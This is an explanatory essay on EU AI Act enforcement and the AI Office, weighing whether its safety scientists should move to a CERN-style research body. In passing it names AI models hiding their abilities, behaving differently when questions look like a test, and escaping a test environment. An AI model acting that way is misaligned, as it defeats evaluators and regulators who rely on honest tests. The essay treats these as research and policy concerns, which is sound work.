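# Separating AI regulation from AI safety research: the case for and against a European body modelled on CERN

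## Who enforces, who tests and who does research in European AI oversight

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have extra duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models, demand information from them and test their models.

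The AI Office also employs scientists who study and test models, and it runs programmes to spread the use of AI in Europe. Some people would move the scientists to a separate research body modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund jointly and which does not enforce rules. Others would keep them alongside the regulator's lawyers. A third group thinks Europe should get enforcement working before it builds any new research institution. "AI safety" can refer to any of this work, so it helps to distinguish between enforcement, safety evaluation and safety research.

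### From a laboratory method to a legal decision

Enforcement, testing and research all address whether a particular AI model helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. In its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the large-scale harms that makers of the most advanced models must address under EU rules.

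Safety research is scientific work on why AI systems behave unsafely and how to measure or prevent it, and it is not tied to a decision about one product. For example, researchers may need a method for measuring whether an AI model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. They cannot ask volunteers to make a real one, so they might choose harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, recruit people with no training in biology, and randomly assign them to use either web search alone or web search and an AI model. They would then have to work out whether the harmless tasks fairly represent the dangerous ones, how much the result depends on coaching the volunteers to use the model, and whether a cheap automated quiz could predict the result of the slow trial with people. The answers may take years, and they are useful for testing any company's model.

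Safety evaluation means testing a particular AI model to find out what dangerous things it can do or tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator applies the method to one version of one company's model, perhaps both with and without the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 volunteers finish the tasks with the model's help, and 10 of another 100 finish them without it. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31 points. So the model probably helps, but how much is quite uncertain. The trial also doesn't show whether someone who can finish the stand-in tasks could make a weapon.

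Enforcement means using legal powers to make companies obey rules, by demanding information, ordering changes, restricting a product or imposing fines. An official now has to decide whether a gap of 20 points is legally serious enough to justify an order, and whether that order should require better safeguards or take the model off the market. The company will probably challenge the choice of tasks and the size of the groups, and the lawyers will then need the researchers' help again.

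### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office before the Act became law, through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy, and is not an independent agency. It comes under that department's annual management plan and draws its officials from the department. Its operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

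The preamble to the decision describes a "twin objective" in EU policy of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks. The Office has tasks under both aims. It develops tools for evaluating models, carries out evaluations, investigates possible infringements and helps prepare the Commission's decisions. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that add to Europe's competitiveness and growth.

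The Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers. The Regulation and Compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions, while the AI Safety unit looks for systemic risks and ways to reduce them, as the Law Society of Ireland reported in *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Most of the other units promote AI or put it to use. According to the news site EUbusiness, Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination encourages adoption through a network of innovation hubs, and AI for Societal Good works with other countries on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. The sixth unit covers health and life science. Regulation and safety are two of the six units, but they had about half of the Office's staff in July 2026 (72 of 145), according to figures in Soares's *Brussels Gains New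 AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

Individual jobs also mix functions. Just before the enforcement powers began, the European Commission announced that the Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist from the University of Oxford, advises on model testing and evaluation as well as on innovation and adoption.

### What the Commission can demand

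The Commission publishes the Act online, article by article, with amendments up to 27 July 2026 worked into the text. It contains four main powers over the makers of general-purpose models:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act obliges a company to draw up, along with any further information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.
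- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model, with its own staff or with outside experts whom the Commission appoints. It must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. The Commission can demand access through an API (a channel through which software sends queries to the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
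- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million.

The fines back up the other powers. The Commission can fine a company that, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the Act's rules on these models, withholds information or supplies misleading information, ignores a measure under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation. The 3% ceiling in Article 101 applies to all four kinds of breach, although Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its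 preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The conditions in Article 93 matter a good deal for the dispute over where scientists should work, because the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Its separate power to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. An order to strengthen a model's safeguards against weapon-making would therefore normally need an evaluation as part of its legal basis. Without one, the Commission can still make binding any commitments a company offers during talks, or fine the company for breaching Article 55. Its power to restrict or withdraw a model also does not explicitly require a prior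 evaluation.

In practice the Commission starts with technical compliance dialogues, which it calls "a first tool of choice" in its answer to the question *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. By late November 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, as Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

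### The scientific panel and the Joint Research Centre

The AI Office also draws on outside scientists. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise on how to classify and evaluate models. According to the Commission, the members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in universities. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, on how far anyone can still monitor what models are doing, and on AI systems that help to improve AI.

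The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning that it can send to the AI Office under Article 90. It can issue one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company on the panel's behalf. The Commission decides whether to act in both cases, and the panel cannot fine a company or give it orders.

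The panel is more independent of AI companies than of the regulator. Article 68, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires members to be independent of AI providers, but it also gives the panel the job of supporting enforcement. The Commission picks the members, and the AI Office provides administrative support. Abate, the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, appears on the Commission's list of panel members as of 5 November 2026. These ties to the regulator do not make the experts' advice unsound.

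The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science and knowledge service, has its own scientists and also commissions outside work. One example is a collection of studies (Joint Research Centre, 2025) on how to assess a model's computing power, capability, reach and risks, which includes Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). The 2024 decision requires the AI Office to work on testing models with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the JRC hosts. The Commission therefore already does some of the research that a new European laboratory might do, but outside the AI Office.

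### Three things that people might want to separate

Calls to "separate science from regulation" can mean quite different reforms.

A reformer may want to separate promoting AI from regulating it, for fear that officials whose job is to spread AI will go easy on the companies that make it. The AI Office does both. The remedy would be to move the innovation units out, and the safety scientists could stay. Moving the scientists out instead would leave the enforcement lawyers in the same office as the people who promote AI.

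Separating the assessment of a risk from the decision about what to do is a different reform. In the weapon example, the assessment is the finding that the model probably helps novices, along with the uncertainty around that finding. The decision must also consider the law, the burden on the company and its users, and how much risk the public should bear. Supporters of this separation fear that officials who already favour a decision will slant the finding to fit it. The Act partly separates the two, since the panel raises alerts and the Commission decides. The separation is weaker inside the AI Office, which both conducts evaluations and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions.

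The case for separating long-term research from enforcement rests mainly on time and working conditions. A study of why models hide their abilities may need five years and may fail. Investigations have deadlines and confidential files, and an urgent case can always pull a scientist off a slower project. A CERN-style body would mainly address this problem. Europe could build one and still leave the AI Office testing models, preparing fines and promoting AI, so the case for the laboratory does not settle whether one office should do all three.

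Each of these separations is also a matter of degree. Scientific assessment and decision-making can be separated functionally, by using different teams and procedures within one organisation, or institutionally, by placing them in different organisations. The AI Office already has separate units for AI Safety and for Regulation and Compliance. Its organisation chart shows less about the procedures that matter, such as whether officials preparing a case can ask for changes to a test report before it is final, and who decides whether to publish it. The JRC falls in between, because it is a separate department with its own scientists but belongs to the Commission, which takes the decisions.

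Enforcement and basic research are easier to assign than safety evaluation. A CERN-style body by definition enforces nothing, and plenty of basic safety research already happens outside the regulator. Who should do safety evaluation is contested because evaluation is scientific work that also gives the regulator evidence. Article 92 of the AI Act covers both uses, allowing the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk.

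A paper in the journal *Science* in February 2026 shows how closely regulation and research can mix. Nine of its authors worked at the AI Office and two at the JRC, all writing in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains that they turned proportionality, a principle of EU law, into criteria for designing tests. A test should give the evaluator enough information about a specific risk. The evaluator should check whether a less burdensome test would provide about as much, and should weigh the information against the burden. In the weapon example, a trial with 200 volunteers would need to reveal something that an automated quiz would miss. A laboratory with no regulatory role might run the trial anyway, out of curiosity or to check the quiz.

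If evaluation moves to a new laboratory, the Commission will have to base some of its orders on tests that another institution designed and ran. If it stays in the AI Office, the Office will still need many of the scientists the laboratory would want to hire.

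## The case for taking safety science out of the regulator

The argument for moving the AI Office's scientists into a separate body rests on five claims, which different people have made, mostly about other institutions. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Innovation, safety and regulation conflict when one organisation pursues all three.
2. Scientists who answer to an enforcer come under pressure to find what suits its policy or its court case.
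3. Companies share more with people who cannot fine them.
4. Leading researchers will not join a regulator.
5. Research needs freedom to follow surprises, while enforcement needs fixed methods that stand up in court.
6. Therefore Europe should put its safety scientists in an institution that enforces nothing.

The case for moving safety science out of the regulator doesn't depend on all five premises. If companies hide dangers from anyone who can fine them, Europe has a reason to build a laboratory that companies trust, even if the AI Office can hire anyone it wants. But the premises support different reforms, and some of those reforms would keep all the scientists in the AI Office.

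### Promoting AI and policing it

In 2024, MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission was looking among its own officials for a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office. Petropoulos and Reddel argued against this in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, an article for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They doubted that any serving EU official had the credentials, since a suitable person could earn six or seven figures at an AI company. They compared the Office with Britain's AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and has no power to punish companies. In under three months, the institute had hired staff with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier labs. After more than 100 days, the AI Office had neither a scientific adviser nor a head for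 its safety unit.

Petropoulos and Reddel question the Office's structure only conditionally. If the Commission failed to fill the two posts "with suitable candidates", they wrote, people should question the sense of "bundling innovation, safety, and regulation all into one organisation", because many of those ambitions conflict. And if the Commission's internal rules excluded outside scientists altogether, the Office might have to confine itself to regulation. A CERN for AI, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had proposed that July, could then take over fostering trustworthy AI.

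The Commission has since filled both posts, though slowly. Euronews (2025) found the adviser's post still empty in May 2025, despite dozens of applications. That December, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, would head the safety unit. The adviser's job went to Abate, who researches how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The Commission's rules therefore allowed it to hire an outside scientist, although the search took more than two years. Whether the head of the safety unit counts as "suitable" depends on whether the job calls for a scientist or for someone who can work effectively within the EU institutions.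 Petropoulos and Reddel seem to have had scientists in mind. Still, on a strict reading, the condition for breaking up the Office has mostly lapsed.

The article is also a weaker precedent for moving safety science than it looks, because it would have a CERN for AI develop and use AI. *Why Europe Needs a CERN for AI*, also from the think tank CFG, would have the laboratory build Europe's own models. Scientists there would judge the safety of the type of product their employer makes. The concern that innovation and safety conflict inside one organisation therefore applies to that laboratory too.

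The general claim about conflicting aims is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the hiring story. An official deciding whether to withdraw a model from the market may know that colleagues have spent a year encouraging hospitals to use it, and that could weigh on the decision even if nobody intervenes. This implies that Europe should separate promoting AI from regulating it, which needn't involve the scientists.

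The worry would look overblown if, after several years, the Office had pursued European developers such as Mistral, whose success it wants, as hard as American ones for similar lapses. It was quick to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the known inquiries are into OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, so they provide little evidence of whether the Office would act as quickly against a European company.

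### Pressure on the findings

In the invented weapon trial from the previous section, the model's help raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Suppose the Commission has sent the company its preliminary findings, and the Office's scientists then run a second trial. This time 15 of 100 volunteers finish the tasks with the model and 10 of 100 without it. The gap is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 14, so the model may not help at all. The scientists' colleagues have worked on the case for months, so this result is unwelcome. Without falsifying anything, the scientists can find respectable reasons to prefer the first trial if they look harder for faults in the second. Perhaps the second group of volunteers had less coaching, or the laboratory tasks were harder.

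The Commission could also press its scientists to find no problems if it wanted to avoid a trade dispute with the United States. Even if the scientists are scrupulous, a company's lawyers can point out to the Court of Justice that the side bringing the case also produced the scientific evidence. A finding from a body with no stake in the case would be harder to attack on that ground.

The closest precedent is in forensic science. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that public crime laboratories become "independent from or autonomous within" police departments and prosecutors' offices, according to *Badly Fragmented Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul*. *Flawed forensics?* quotes the committee's co-chair, Harry Edwards, as saying that "law enforcement shouldn't drive the science." The committee's wording would allow a laboratory to stay inside the police department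 if it ran itself and set its own budget priorities. The precedent therefore supports separating the assessment of a risk from the decision about it, but the assessors might not need a separate institution. In the AI Office, this could mean that the safety unit settles its methods before a trial, controls its own budget and publishes its report without the case team's approval.

A research body without enforcement powers can still face political pressure. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has never been able to fine anyone, yet its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards narrower national security concerns, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A European laboratory would depend on its member states for money, and they might have strong views about which risks it should study or which country's companies should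 look good in its findings.

When officials call for "independent" evaluation of AI, they often mean independent of someone other than the regulator. In November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it and of non-European actors, and they also ask for effective enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office could in principle provide both the evaluation and the enforcement.

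The best evidence against this premise would come from outside teams repeating a few dozen of the Office's evaluations without knowing what the case lawyers hoped to find. If their results matched the Office's, including in cases where those results defeated the Commission's argument, then the pressure on the scientists would be either small or well controlled. After four months of enforcement, no such record exists.

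### What companies will share

On 1 December 1974 an airliner flying to Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that this airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other companies. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by creating a reporting programme. According to General Aviation News (2012), the programme received no reports, because pilots would not confess to an agency that could take away their licences.

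The FAA then asked NASA, a research agency with no enforcement role in aviation, to run the system instead. The system began operating in April 1976 and had received more than 558,000 reports about 26 years later. This is probably the best evidence for separating science from enforcement, because reports began to arrive while the people, the planes and the regulator stayed much the same.

However, other things changed besides the host. The FAA gives people who report within 10 days limited immunity from enforcement action, and NASA may not pass on anything that might reveal who they are. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the reporting system's bulletin, lists four founding principles: voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. It's hard to say how much of the system's success is due to its independence. A regulator that promised immunity and anonymity might also have received plenty of reports,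 if pilots had believed the promise.

Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA can take the names out of a pilot's report and pass on the lesson because hundreds of thousands of people fly planes, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If the laboratory reported that a model had escaped from its test environment, readers could identify the company almost at once, however carefully the laboratory edited the report. The laboratory would then have to choose between telling the AI Office, which would give companies a reason to withhold information next time, and keeping quiet about a danger that the Office has the power to stop. The Commission could still demand the documents from the company under Article 91, but it would have to know what to ask for.

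A safety body that relies on companies' trust can suffer something like regulatory capture even if it doesn't regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) studied the British, American and Japanese institutes, none of which had regulatory powers. It describes their relationship with industry as productively close, and reports critics' concern that this closeness might affect their impartiality. A tester who sees a model only because the company allows it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

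Unlike the worry about slanted findings, this premise does call for institutional separation. A company that fears a fine is unlikely to relax just because the safety scientists and the lawyers work in different units of one office. The premise would fail if the AI Office, using its legal powers, regularly got earlier and deeper access to models than bodies that can only ask. Those bodies have had mixed results so far. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Britain's institute was the only non-American body Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of its Mythos model. But Anthropic reportedly didn't give the institute the later Mythos 5.1 before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

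### Who will take the job

Petropoulos and Reddel call talent "the number one bottleneck", and their argument about recruitment has held up best. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from around autumn 2025, reports that pay scales are rigid, hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission feels pressure to balance nationalities. Many of the few Europeans with the right skills would rather live in London or Paris than in Brussels. Britain's institute can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also credited its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy.

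These obstacles come from the Commission's terms of employment and from the labour market, and have little to do with fining companies. A regulator with the British institute's freedoms might recruit quite well, and a separate laboratory would have the same trouble if it kept the same pay scales and citizenship rule. The evidence therefore supports changing how Europe employs AI scientists, and a new institution is one way to do that.

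A stronger version of the premise is that the work itself puts researchers off. Many good researchers want to choose their problems, publish their results and work beside people who are better than they are. Regulatory casework offers less of this. A scientist might spend a year on one company's confidential file and have nothing to show future employers. If the work is the problem, higher pay alone won't fix it, and the remedy is to separate long-term research from enforcement.

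Some strong researchers have joined anyway. Jan Brauner, of the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND, was the safety unit's first staff member, and Simon Möller came from Google. Friederike Grosse-Holz left Britain's institute for the AI Office, though at least two of the Office's staff have moved the other way. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, counted ten of its own among the 60 members of the Act's scientific panel. The panel is weaker evidence, because people can advise a regulator for a few days a month without giving up a university job. The claim that strong researchers will not join a regulator is therefore clearly too strong, though they may well join less often. The Office could learn a lot by asking everyone who turns down an offer whether the reason was the pay, living in Brussels, the hiring wait or the work itself. If hardly anyone named the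 work, recruitment would not be a reason to separate science from enforcement.

### Surprises and fixed methods

The scientists running the weapon trial might notice that the model becomes less helpful whenever the volunteers' questions look like part of a test. A researcher would want to stop and study this, since it might mean that the whole method underestimates the danger. But the enforcement team has a deadline and has told the company how the trial will work, so it needs the scientists to finish the trial as designed.

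*Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) describes research as a spectrum from pure to applied. Scientists doing purer research can't say in advance what they will find and can change direction quickly when they learn something new, while a practical problem constrains those doing more applied work. Frazier, an American law professor, thinks the most useful research on AI risks lies near the pure end, because a broad search is more likely to turn up risks that nobody anticipated. Scientific work to prepare a regulator's case against one company falls at the far applied end.

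The methods for testing frontier models would also be hard to defend in court. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, wrote in July 2026 that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once models reach the top scores on a benchmark, it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Evaluators don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate means little once the company has changed the model. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that testing involves decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop. Companies currently make many of these decisions themselves and don't have to disclose them as decisions.

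If a scientist discovers that last year's standard test was misleading, the public needs to know, but a regulator that has based an order on that test has a reason to want the correction made quietly. This is a strong argument for making some researchers independent of the regulator, but a weaker one for moving all of them. When testing methods are unsettled, it is also more important for the regulator's lawyers to have colleagues who know which tests no longer work.

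Nguyen and colleagues would separate the people who define "safe" and "tested" from those who build the testing tools and those who run the evaluations, and would keep industry money away from the definitions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. Neither article recommends simply splitting science from enforcement, and both proposals could work whether or not the AI Office keeps its scientists.

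The conflict between unpredictable research and enforcement deadlines is a reason to separate long-term research from enforcement. It is not a reason to move product evaluation, which could stay where it is or be decided on other grounds. Staff records could show whether the conflict is real. If the Office's scientists finished projects lasting several years, dropped methods that stopped working and rarely had to abandon their research for an urgent case, then a protected research team inside the Office would be doing what the separate laboratory is meant to do.

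### Frazier's research-regulation cycle

Frazier also gives a more general account of how research and regulation fit together, which he calls the research-regulation cycle. Scientists first study the risks of a new technology and turn what they learn into recommendations for policymakers. Regulators act on the recommendations and then fund research into the remaining questions, which starts the cycle again. He thinks lawmakers, including those in the EU, have mostly rushed to regulate AI before doing enough of the research.

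His main example is the car. Insurers, governments and others send information about accidents to two American bodies, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Engineers at both use it to design crash tests that expose weak points in new cars. They publish the protocols and results, regulators then update safety standards and reporting requirements, and the next generation of cars faces tougher tests. For decades, people learned about the dangers of cars mainly from accidents, until insurers realised that safer cars would mean fewer claims and developed crash tests. Regulators took more notice of the findings once evidence showed that laws based on them saved lives.

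Frazier concludes from this that research on risk needs large and stable funding, expertise, and independence. The funding is usually public, because finding dangers earns little money. The expertise he has in mind is like that of the IIHS, where fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the tests on new vehicle models, and have worked there for decades on average. Independence matters because political pressure, financial constraints or ties to industry can narrow what researchers study and make others doubt their results. Frazier doubted that a proposed American computing resource for AI researchers would be independent. He expected its researchers to lack full control of their agendas, because it would have had to keep asking Congress for money while promising to promote innovation.

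The requirements are sensible, but they don't determine where Europe's scientists should work. The pressures on independence that Frazier describes come from politicians, funders and industry, so they are more relevant to the AI Office's duty to promote AI than to its power to fine. A separate laboratory could fail all three requirements if its member states gave it short budgets and told it to help European companies compete. Frazier doubts that a CERN for AI would work and prefers a body like the UN's climate panel.

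The cycle also puts research before rules, but one organisation can do both in that order. Frazier's own example includes NHTSA, which crash-tests cars and is the federal regulator of car safety. He cites an NHTSA order as an example of regulators updating their reporting requirements. American drivers get crash tests from both NHTSA and an institute that can't punish anyone, and carmakers have to respond to both.

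## What a European body modelled on CERN would look like

People who want a separate home for AI safety science often point to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which has done leading physics for about seventy years without regulating anyone. However, some of the reasons CERN works are specific to particle physics. People also use "CERN for AI" to mean quite different institutions, some of which would do hardly any safety research.

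### How CERN works

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could afford to match the American laboratories on its own. In a statement to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed that several countries share a laboratory. Eleven countries signed a first agreement in early 1952, and by 1954 twelve had ratified the treaty that founded CERN. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, puts the whole process at about four and a half years.

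According to Seifert's informal and loosely sourced history, American officials backed the plan partly because a shared laboratory without reactors would bring in West Germany and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If this is right, the founders could make CERN open partly because they had left out the most dangerous work, which is relevant to a similar body for AI.

The treaty confines CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and keeps it out of military work, as Frazier explains. The treaty also requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state sends two delegates to the governing council, a leading scientist and a science administrator. Each state has one vote, however much it pays, though the council usually reaches consensus. The council appoints a director-general, typically a European physicist who already knows how CERN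 works, to run the laboratory for five years.

CERN's members pay mainly according to their national income, averaged over three years. A country in financial trouble can arrange to pay later. CERN doesn't promise that a country will receive contracts worth as much as it contributes. Several members closed their own physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to Geneva.

CERN's machines are in one place, but many of the researchers who use them visit for a few months or years and then return to their universities with what they have learned. About 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries work on CERN's experiments, and 170 data centres in 36 countries analyse the results.

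CERN has no authority over anyone outside its own laboratory. It can't inspect a nuclear power station, stop another laboratory's experiment or fine a company.

### Which of these features suit AI

Sharing a big collider makes sense because it is unique and lasts for decades. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and is still CERN's main machine, while the laboratory hopes to build the far bigger successor described by Feresin (2026) in *CERN's next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe*. But AI chips last about four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, and large technology companies own enormous numbers of them. A European data centre would therefore age quickly and wouldn't be the only place to do the work. This is a serious problem for a laboratory that wants to train frontier models, but less of a problem for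 one that studies existing models, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

Physicists at CERN study protons, which nobody owns and which behave the same way in every laboratory, whereas the most capable AI models belong to a few companies that decide who may examine them and how closely. A European laboratory could pay for ordinary access, but customers can't see a model's internal workings or how the company trained it. The laboratory could instead study models whose makers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, though these aren't always the most capable models. It could also train its own models or ask companies for deeper access. The Commission can demand such access under Article 92 of the AI Act, but a body without enforcement powers would have no such right of its own. The nearest equivalent to CERN's collider may therefore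 be access to the companies' models, which the laboratory couldn't secure with funding alone.

CERN's duty to publish suits only part of safety research. Publishing a better method for spotting models that behave differently when tested would benefit everybody. But suppose the weapon trial from the earlier sections showed that the model mostly helped novices with one difficult laboratory step. Publishing the volunteers' conversations with the model would give the same help to anyone who read them. The laboratory could publish the size of the effect and the statistical method, and keep the tasks and conversations secret. Outsiders would then find its work harder to check, which would make its findings less useful to a regulator who has to defend them in court.

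Secrecy also complicates the system of visiting scientists. Frazier points out that although the United States and Japan are close allies, American law keeps Japanese nationals out of sensitive research that the US government sponsors. Japan would probably have to change its own laws considerably before the two countries could exchange sensitive information. A European laboratory would probably need vetted staff for its most dangerous work and could let visitors work on the rest.

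CERN's visiting system may be the most useful thing to copy for that less sensitive work. Some good researchers will not take a job at a regulator, and a university professor might not want a permanent job at a new laboratory. A year's visit is a much smaller commitment. Visits would also spread testing skills to universities across Europe, including in countries that could not afford their own AI safety institute.

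The council and its voting rule would be easy to write into a treaty, but governments might be unwilling to give scientists so much control. They had little to lose by doing so at CERN, since a collider makes no products and has no obvious military use, whereas AI has many commercial and military uses. Frazier notes that President Emmanuel Macron has promised public money for French AI "champions" and that South Korea wants to be among the top three AI powers. He doubts that countries with such ambitions would pool their computers and experts as CERN's members pooled their physics laboratories.

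CERN's founders also agreed on the laboratory's purpose, whereas governments disagree about which AI risks matter and what research on them should involve. A new treaty would take time, and if it took as long as CERN's, chips bought when it was proposed would be wearing out by the time the last country ratified it.

A European AI body could easily share CERN's lack of power over others, but this would be a bigger drawback in AI than in physics. Nobody has to give an order when physicists discover a particle. If the AI body discovered that a model on the market could help people make weapons, it would depend on others to believe the finding and act on it.

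### Four institutions that people call a "CERN for AI"

In 2017 Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising the AI industry, proposed in the *New York Times* an international project like CERN to teach machines to read, which is research into making AI more capable. By 2023 he was discussing a CERN for AI as part of global governance. With Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student at Stanford, he called for tools to measure how much misinformation there is and how much AI adds to it. Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a project for a course on AI governance, found it unclear whether other proposals aimed at safety or at better AI.

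The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. A comment under the post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which the commenter wrote with the AI model Claude, sums up the catalogue. By that account, people have used the label for a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. Sorting the proposals by what the institution would actually produce gives a slightly different list:

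- A safety research centre would study why AI systems behave unsafely and how to prevent it. Ho and colleagues describe one, which they call the "AI Safety Project", in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. They worry that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, and that those companies might refuse access. Chatham House also discusses a "CERN for AI" as a way to fill a gap, since no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI.
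- A testing institute would evaluate particular models, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Frazier asks whether an international body should only test what companies submit or should also develop ways to reduce the risks.
- A shared computing facility would help scientists use AI in their own fields. In April 2024 the Commission's chief scientific advisers asked for a "state-of-the-art facility for academic research", as Science|Business (2024) reported. Critics found the plan too narrow, too spread out across Europe and without a concrete budget. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, called on scientists to organise after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
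- A frontier laboratory would build the most capable models itself. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, imagines many countries and companies pooling their resources in one civilian project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a version that would move all frontier training runs into one facility, alongside an international agency that monitors everyone else's computing.

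The case for taking scientists out of the AI Office supports the safety research centre most directly. It also partly supports a testing institute, although the AI Office would then depend on another body's evidence. A shared computing facility might help a chemist find a new drug, but it wouldn't establish whether a frontier model was safe. The worldwide frontier laboratory would mean reorganising the whole industry, which Europe couldn't do alone.

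The most vocal European campaign for a CERN for AI aims to restore Europe's "technological sovereignty" more than to make AI safe. It comes from CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, whose board chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, argue for one large research centre. CAIRNE, then called CLAIRE, had earlier proposed an "AI moonshot", which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists among several rival plans for trustworthy AI made in Europe. A politician who agrees to a CERN for AI could therefore mean almost any of these institutions.

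### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

*Building CERN for AI* is the most detailed design for a European version. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), and two of them also wrote the article about the AI Office's search for a scientific adviser. The proposed laboratory would "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. It is also meant to make Europe more competitive and secure "from day one", and eventually to be able to advance the world's most powerful systems.

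Its research would fall into four areas:

- Foundational research would look for ways to understand what happens inside models, to make their reasoning more reliable, and to design models with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour.
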